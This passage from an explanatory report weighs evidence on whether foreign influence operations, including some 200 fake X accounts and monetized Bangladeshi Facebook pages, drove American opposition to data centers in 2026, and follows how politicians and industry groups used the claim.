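Even a large audience would not show that the posts influenced anyone. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can judge influence only by comparing how people behave with how they would probably have behaved without the operation. Nobody has published such a comparison for foreign posts about data centers. Alethea, which warned of stalled permits and "radicalized opposition" in its analysis, told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that "to suggest so would be dishonest".

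The best evidence on the effects of covert posts comes from a study of the 2016 Russian campaign, which was far larger than this one. Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users more than once during the election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarization or votes.

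Their data suggest several reasons. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian posts. Strong Republicans, most of whom presumably supported Donald Trump already, had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Posts from other sources also far outnumbered the Russian ones. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

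The study can't rule out small effects or effects on other platforms, and it can't show whether people read the posts in their feeds. But it found that most exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people already followed. Posts that nobody shares, like those Linvill found, cannot spread this way.

Other research shows that foreign content can persuade people who watch it. For *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly built a copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for at least four minutes. They randomly assigned people to see videos by pro-China influencers, videos from Chinese state media, or videos unrelated to China. The influencers improved people's opinions of China, its economy and its political system, while state media worsened opinions of China.

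That experiment doesn't contradict the Russian study. The researchers showed the videos to participants, some of whom could not skip them. They asked for opinions right afterward, so the results don't show how long the change lasted. The videos also praised China, which is a different task from turning Americans against a building project in their county.

How persuasive a post is seems to depend a good deal on who posts it. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, found that progressive creators shifted their followers' political positions. Its exploratory results suggest that creators who seldom discussed politics persuaded through the trust they had built, while more political creators persuaded through the amount of material their followers received. The data center accounts had neither advantage. "Thomas Jackson",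 for example, was a stranger to readers and was gone within days.

The timing also makes a large effect on public opinion unlikely. The Next Web reports that a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points from February and March. The posts Linvill recovered, at least, had stopped before the February and March survey.

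## How the finding was used in American politics

Politicians, investors and industry groups had been blaming China for the opposition to data centers since at least April 2026, four months before X's announcement. Most alleged that American activists were receiving foreign money. That is a different charge from running fake accounts, and it needs different evidence, such as tax filings or bank records. Those who blamed China often made both charges together, as if proving one helped prove the other.

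### The claim before X's announcement

On 5 May, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) described a theory just emerging in Washington that China was encouraging the backlash. The head of the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, had written that Beijing was "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". The evidence was a Washington Free Beacon article about Chinese state media reports on rising energy costs linked to data centers. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, thought state media were probably "riding that wave" of division over AI and had not started it.

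Most later versions of the theory drew on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published on 18 May. The institute promotes Bitcoin and argues for more American computing infrastructure. It alleged three sources of foreign influence, none of which was a network of fake accounts.

The institute first cited Chinese state media, pointing to an October 2025 CGTN video that blamed data centers for a spike in American energy prices and a similar China Daily article from March 2026. Both outlets published these under their own names. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* notes that American and other foreign outlets had run many stories on the same subjects.

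The second was Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai who sold his company and gave much of the money to left-wing nonprofits. The institute cited a Fox News review that found he gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. Singham has denied working for any government. The institute's evidence that his network opposes data centers is fairly weak, since most of the publications it lists are about American restrictions on chip exports. Its best example is a January 2026 article by the antiwar group CodePink that criticized two of Meta's data centers by name.

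The third was foreign billionaires, whose foundations had given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. The same report gives a narrower figure of $39 million for 12 groups that oppose data centers, but that money came mainly from Swiss, British and Danish donors. A foundation may also fund a group's climate work without knowing or caring about its position on data centers. Several groups named in the report denied any Chinese funding or involvement, according to NPR.

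Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, was backing Stratos, a Utah data center project originally planned to cover about twice the area of Manhattan. After local opposition grew in May, he said his team had studied IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah", which he named as Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy. Asked whether he was suggesting that the Chinese Communist Party had paid for a campaign against his project, he called it "an irrefutable fact", 404 Media reported.

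An IP address can suggest where someone was when they posted, but it doesn't show who funded an organization in Salt Lake City. Both organizations denied the accusation. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, which makes millions of dollars in secret funding from Beijing unlikely. O'Leary later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size. By late August, the nonprofits he had accused had sued him, according to Deseret News.

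In Axios's *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, industry groups said that China, its proxies and countries in its sphere of influence were behind a barrage of social media posts, though they admitted that they could not say how many. The examples Axios printed came from South Asia, Africa, Poland and Bangladesh. None came from China, and posting from another country does not show that someone is working for China. One post repeated a complaint, which the New York Times had also covered, that a Meta data center in Georgia had ruined its neighbors' water pressure. Another exaggerated a real prediction by BlackRock's chief executive.

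### Pages run for advertising money

The Bangladeshi examples were Facebook pages, and they probably reached far more Americans than X's 200 accounts. One page, "Indiana Life", had 44,000 followers. 404 Media found hundreds of such pages, many sharing versions of one AI-generated image in which a farmer had mowed a protest message against data centers into a field. The Michigan version added a lake, and the Kentucky version mentioned bourbon and horses. Many of the images 404 Media found had thousands of likes.

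These pages appear to be run for profit. Their owners earn money from advertising and links, so they post whatever Americans will react to. One Alabama football page posted that a local mother and daughter had refused $26 million for their farm. The story was mostly true, but it had happened in Kentucky. Dina Sadek of Graphika told WIRED that many pages with administrators in Bangladesh might exist only "for monetization purposes". If so, they followed public opinion to make money, and Beijing need not have been involved.

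### Requests to investigate in June and July

Members of Congress took up the theory before OpenAI published anything about fake accounts. Portuondo (2026) reported in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that on 4 June three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by its chair, Brett Guthrie, said there was "strong evidence" of foreign influence campaigns. They asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing by 18 June, but it is unclear whether they got one.

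Guthrie's letter relied on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and by Power The Future, a right-leaning group that wrote about environmental organizations and their donors. The reports showed funding relationships, similar messages and shared ideology, but Portuondo notes that neither established direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for moratoriums, called the claims "disingenuous attacks" tied to Big Tech.

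Views within the Trump administration differed. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said the opposition was "not organic and local" and blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for some of it. On the day of Guthrie's letter, Trump was asked whether he was worried that China was funding the movement. He said he was not, adding, "They do things to us, and we do things to them."

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation on 10 June, the day OpenAI's report came out. In his letter, *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), he cited Singham's nonprofits, foreign donors, and a panel on the dangers of AI to which Senator Bernie Sanders had invited two Chinese scholars. He did not mention OpenAI or fake accounts. He accepted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources.

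Cotton presented an important accusation as a finding when he wrote that various investigations "have found" that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. The Bitcoin Policy Institute attributes that phrase to a charge sheet by the Delhi police in a case against NewsClick, an Indian news site. Cotton acknowledged that prosecutors had not charged any organization in the network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register with the government.

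Later letters could cite OpenAI's report for some evidence about actual Chinese operators, but they still called for investigations of nonprofits. On 21 July, six House Republicans cited the report in a letter to the Justice Department (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They also listed the Bitcoin Policy Institute's allegations and asked about foreign funding, lobbying registration and the misuse of nonprofit status. An investigation of those issues could uncover hidden donations, but it would be poorly suited to finding a contractor in China who makes cartoons with ChatGPT.

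### Reactions to X's post

Some politicians in both parties accepted X's announcement. Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman from Florida, said that China and other adversaries were running psychological operations to divide Americans, "and it has been working". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, shared his comment and added "true". Both men treated the operations as successful, although X had given no evidence that they had worked. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote of China that "they want us to lose", a claim about motives that is easier to defend.

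Investors also welcomed the news. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, said there were many foreign operations "trying to divide the USA". Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that the negative sentiment about data centers "started with China", according to the Washington Free Beacon. This is unlikely, because American towns and counties had been restricting data centers since 2023, and the earliest Chinese attack on data centers in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report is the video from October 2025.

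The Daily Wire reported that the bots were "prompting states like Maine to pass bans", although Maine had no such ban. Its legislature passed an 18-month freeze on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April, and an attempt to override the veto failed five days later.

Chris Stewart, the former congressman, thought the real number of accounts was "probably 200,000", but he warned developers against telling a community that China had duped it, because "some of their concerns are real". Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which favors new technology, told Deseret News that it was "overstating the fact" to say the Chinese Communist Party was driving the debate on social media.

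### The argument that the accounts are part of something larger

There is a serious argument for worrying about the accounts even if nobody read their posts. China has trouble getting advanced chips and cannot build AI data centers as fast as the United States. Sam Lyman, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's head of research, argues that Beijing therefore gains if Americans slow construction. According to the institute, China also pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers while its English-language media warn Americans about American ones. FDD also cites a precedent from 2022, when Chinese accounts posing as Texans attacked plans for rare earth plants.

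Platforms also catch only some fake accounts. The Washington Free Beacon argues that if China is operating on X, it is probably also operating on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Facebook. On this view, the 200 accounts are a minimum, and their likes don't measure the campaign's full reach.

The motive is plausible, and surely some accounts remain unfound, but this reasoning doesn't show whether there are a hundred more or a hundred thousand. Researchers who looked elsewhere had found little. By June, Graphika had been following the opposition to data centers for a year on several platforms, including Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok. Sadek said it had seen no organized foreign campaign except the Bangladeshi pages and a network with AI-generated avatars that only occasionally mentioned American technology companies. Graphika concluded that Americans were leading the conversation.

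Linvill told NPR that he could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but he saw no need for it to do so, since real people were already making the case against data centers with conviction.

### Why the opposition does not need China to explain it

It was hard to blame China for the decision by Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, to freeze data center approvals. On 28 August, shortly after the freeze, Fox News asked him whether China was driving concerns about data centers. Abbott agreed that China was trying to influence the debate but said this had nothing to do with his decision, which he had made "by listening to and working with constituents". He also said the projects would need five times as much power as Texas could currently supply, The Next Web reported. Abbott was unlikely to admit being swayed by Chinese propaganda, but the power shortage gave him a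 good reason to freeze approvals regardless of it.

Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who once ran corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios something similar. If Abbott and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, agree on something, he said, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop". He thought Big Tech was using the theory to change the subject. A foreign campaign could fool both parties, but it would have to be much larger than the one X described.

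Nimmo's point that the debate already existed is more useful, because he had seen the operators' prompts, which built on existing news stories.

Some people who want more data centers think the theory is bad politics. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, called pretending that anxiety about AI was fake "the surest path to failure", according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. DiResta compares the theory to some people on the left blaming "Russian bots" after 2016, when a real foreign operation also gave people an excuse not to listen to their opponents.

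### What the polls can show

Polls found widespread opposition, but they asked about different things.

| Date | Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2026 | University of Pennsylvania | New data centers in the person's area | 49% opposed |
| May 2026 | Gallup | Building data centers in the person's community | 71% somewhat or strongly opposed |
| Early August 2026 | University of Pennsylvania | New data centers in the person's area | 61% opposed |
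| 25 August 2026 (release date) | YouGov | Whether new data centers are good or bad for the country | 24% good, 47% bad |

YouGov's question was about the country, and people can think data centers are good for the country without wanting one nearby. Gallup's result is also hard to compare with the University of Pennsylvania's. A single series combining them would show opposition rising 22 points by May and then falling 10, but differences in the two pollsters' questions or samples more likely explain that swing. The two Pennsylvania surveys are the best guide to change over time.

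Posts from January could have affected the first Pennsylvania survey, but measuring that effect would require a comparable survey from before January. The bot farm could explain the 12-point rise after that first survey only if those posts had a delayed effect or its other accounts kept posting into the spring and summer.

The size of the change is a bigger problem for the theory. Twelve percent of American adults is more than 30 million people, while the accounts Linvill found probably had a few thousand views at most. Between the two surveys, Americans also heard a lot about data centers from local officials, news stories and their neighbors, and that could easily account for the change.

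The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites Virginia polls in which support for new data centers fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in April 2026. These polls don't help to settle the question, because support may have fallen before January, after it or both.

### The companies' own interests

Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a Big Tech company with a "vested interest" in building them. He recommended taking potentially political research "with a pinch of salt". The Daily Caller News Foundation noted that OpenAI is a lead partner in Stargate, a project to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. Musk's AI businesses also depend on data centers.

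Both companies could benefit if Americans came to associate opposition to data centers with China. OpenAI somewhat encouraged that association by calling AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" in the same sentence where it accused the operators of testing messages against that infrastructure.

But both companies also published facts that they would probably have left out if they had wanted only to discredit their critics. OpenAI reported that the posts had failed to spread. X called the debate over data centers legitimate and said that only 200 of the bot farm's 200,000 accounts had posted about the subject, when it could have given just the larger number.

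OpenAI deserves more credit for this than X, because X withheld its figures on reach, which would have limited the claim most. Linvill's check matters for the same reason. He works for a university, has no obvious stake in data centers, and confirmed that the accounts existed but found no audience for them. Woolley's warning should also cover groups outside Big Tech. Industry associations, investors such as O'Leary, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute all want more computing infrastructure, and they made much bolder claims than OpenAI did.

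### The midterm campaign

Senator Tommy Tuberville, the Republican nominee for governor of Alabama, made a similar claim before X's announcement, telling a business conference in August that "we're getting a lot of negative propaganda from China". His Democratic opponent, Doug Jones, proposed a one-year moratorium on data centers and held several campaign events on the issue, according to Alabama Daily News.

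Politicians who blamed China for opposition to data centers risked insulting voters who were already angry about the projects. In Utah, Senate President Stuart Adams lost his seat in June after speeding O'Leary's project toward approval. A Deseret News and Hinckley Institute poll found that 60 percent of Utah voters opposed the project and 26 percent favored it.

Commentators also used OpenAI's report against supporters of a national moratorium. Rosen (2026) wrote in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were giving China "unwitting assistance". He also conceded that the Chinese campaign seemed to have had little effect. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had introduced their moratorium bill in March, and Rosen offered no evidence that the posts had influenced them.

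### Official follow-up to December 2026

After X's announcement, Congress continued to focus on nonprofits. On 10 September, the House science committee wrote to the Sierra Club, 350.org and other groups about their foreign funders, according to ICNL's *Congressional Investigations*, a tracker of inquiries into American nonprofits.

The accounts themselves came up five days later, at a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on covert foreign influence. IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026) reports that Lyman gave both of X's numbers correctly. He testified that "two things can be true at once," meaning that there was a foreign campaign and Americans also had genuine concerns. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny but wanted Congress to examine Trump's foreign business relationships too.

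Lyman made larger claims about Singham's network, saying it had affected 21 campaigns in 14 states and contributed to 10 moratoriums, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects. Even if the network were solely responsible for all 11 moratoriums and bans, they would be about 2 percent of the more than 500 local restrictions The Information had counted by August. They would be a larger share of the stricter counts, but still a minority.

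On 23 September, Jason Smith, chair of the House Ways and Means Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Internal Revenue Service to investigate nonprofits that they linked to the party. Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, report that the two men alleged a campaign through both tax-exempt groups and social media. The two men cited reports by OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, but OpenAI had described a company in China and had not connected it to any American nonprofit.

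Smith had told NOTUS months earlier that his committee had "tracked down Chinese money" in nonprofits organizing protests. In July, the committee subpoenaed three organizations linked to Singham for records of their foreign funding and their communications with him. On 13 October, it sent them further letters that appeared to threaten to subpoena their staff to testify. The subpoenaed records might show whether Chinese money paid for protests, but they are unlikely to reveal who ran the accounts on X.

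In June, FDD had called for sanctions on Chinese influence contractors and the officials who hire them, a response that fits the fake accounts better. The government would first have to identify those contractors and officials, but neither OpenAI nor X had publicly named a company.

The requests continued after the midterms. On 3 December, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links to anti-data center* that Fallon, a Texas Republican, had asked the Justice Department to look into an alleged Chinese campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland. Fallon had also signed the July letter asking the department to investigate foreign influence on AI policy.
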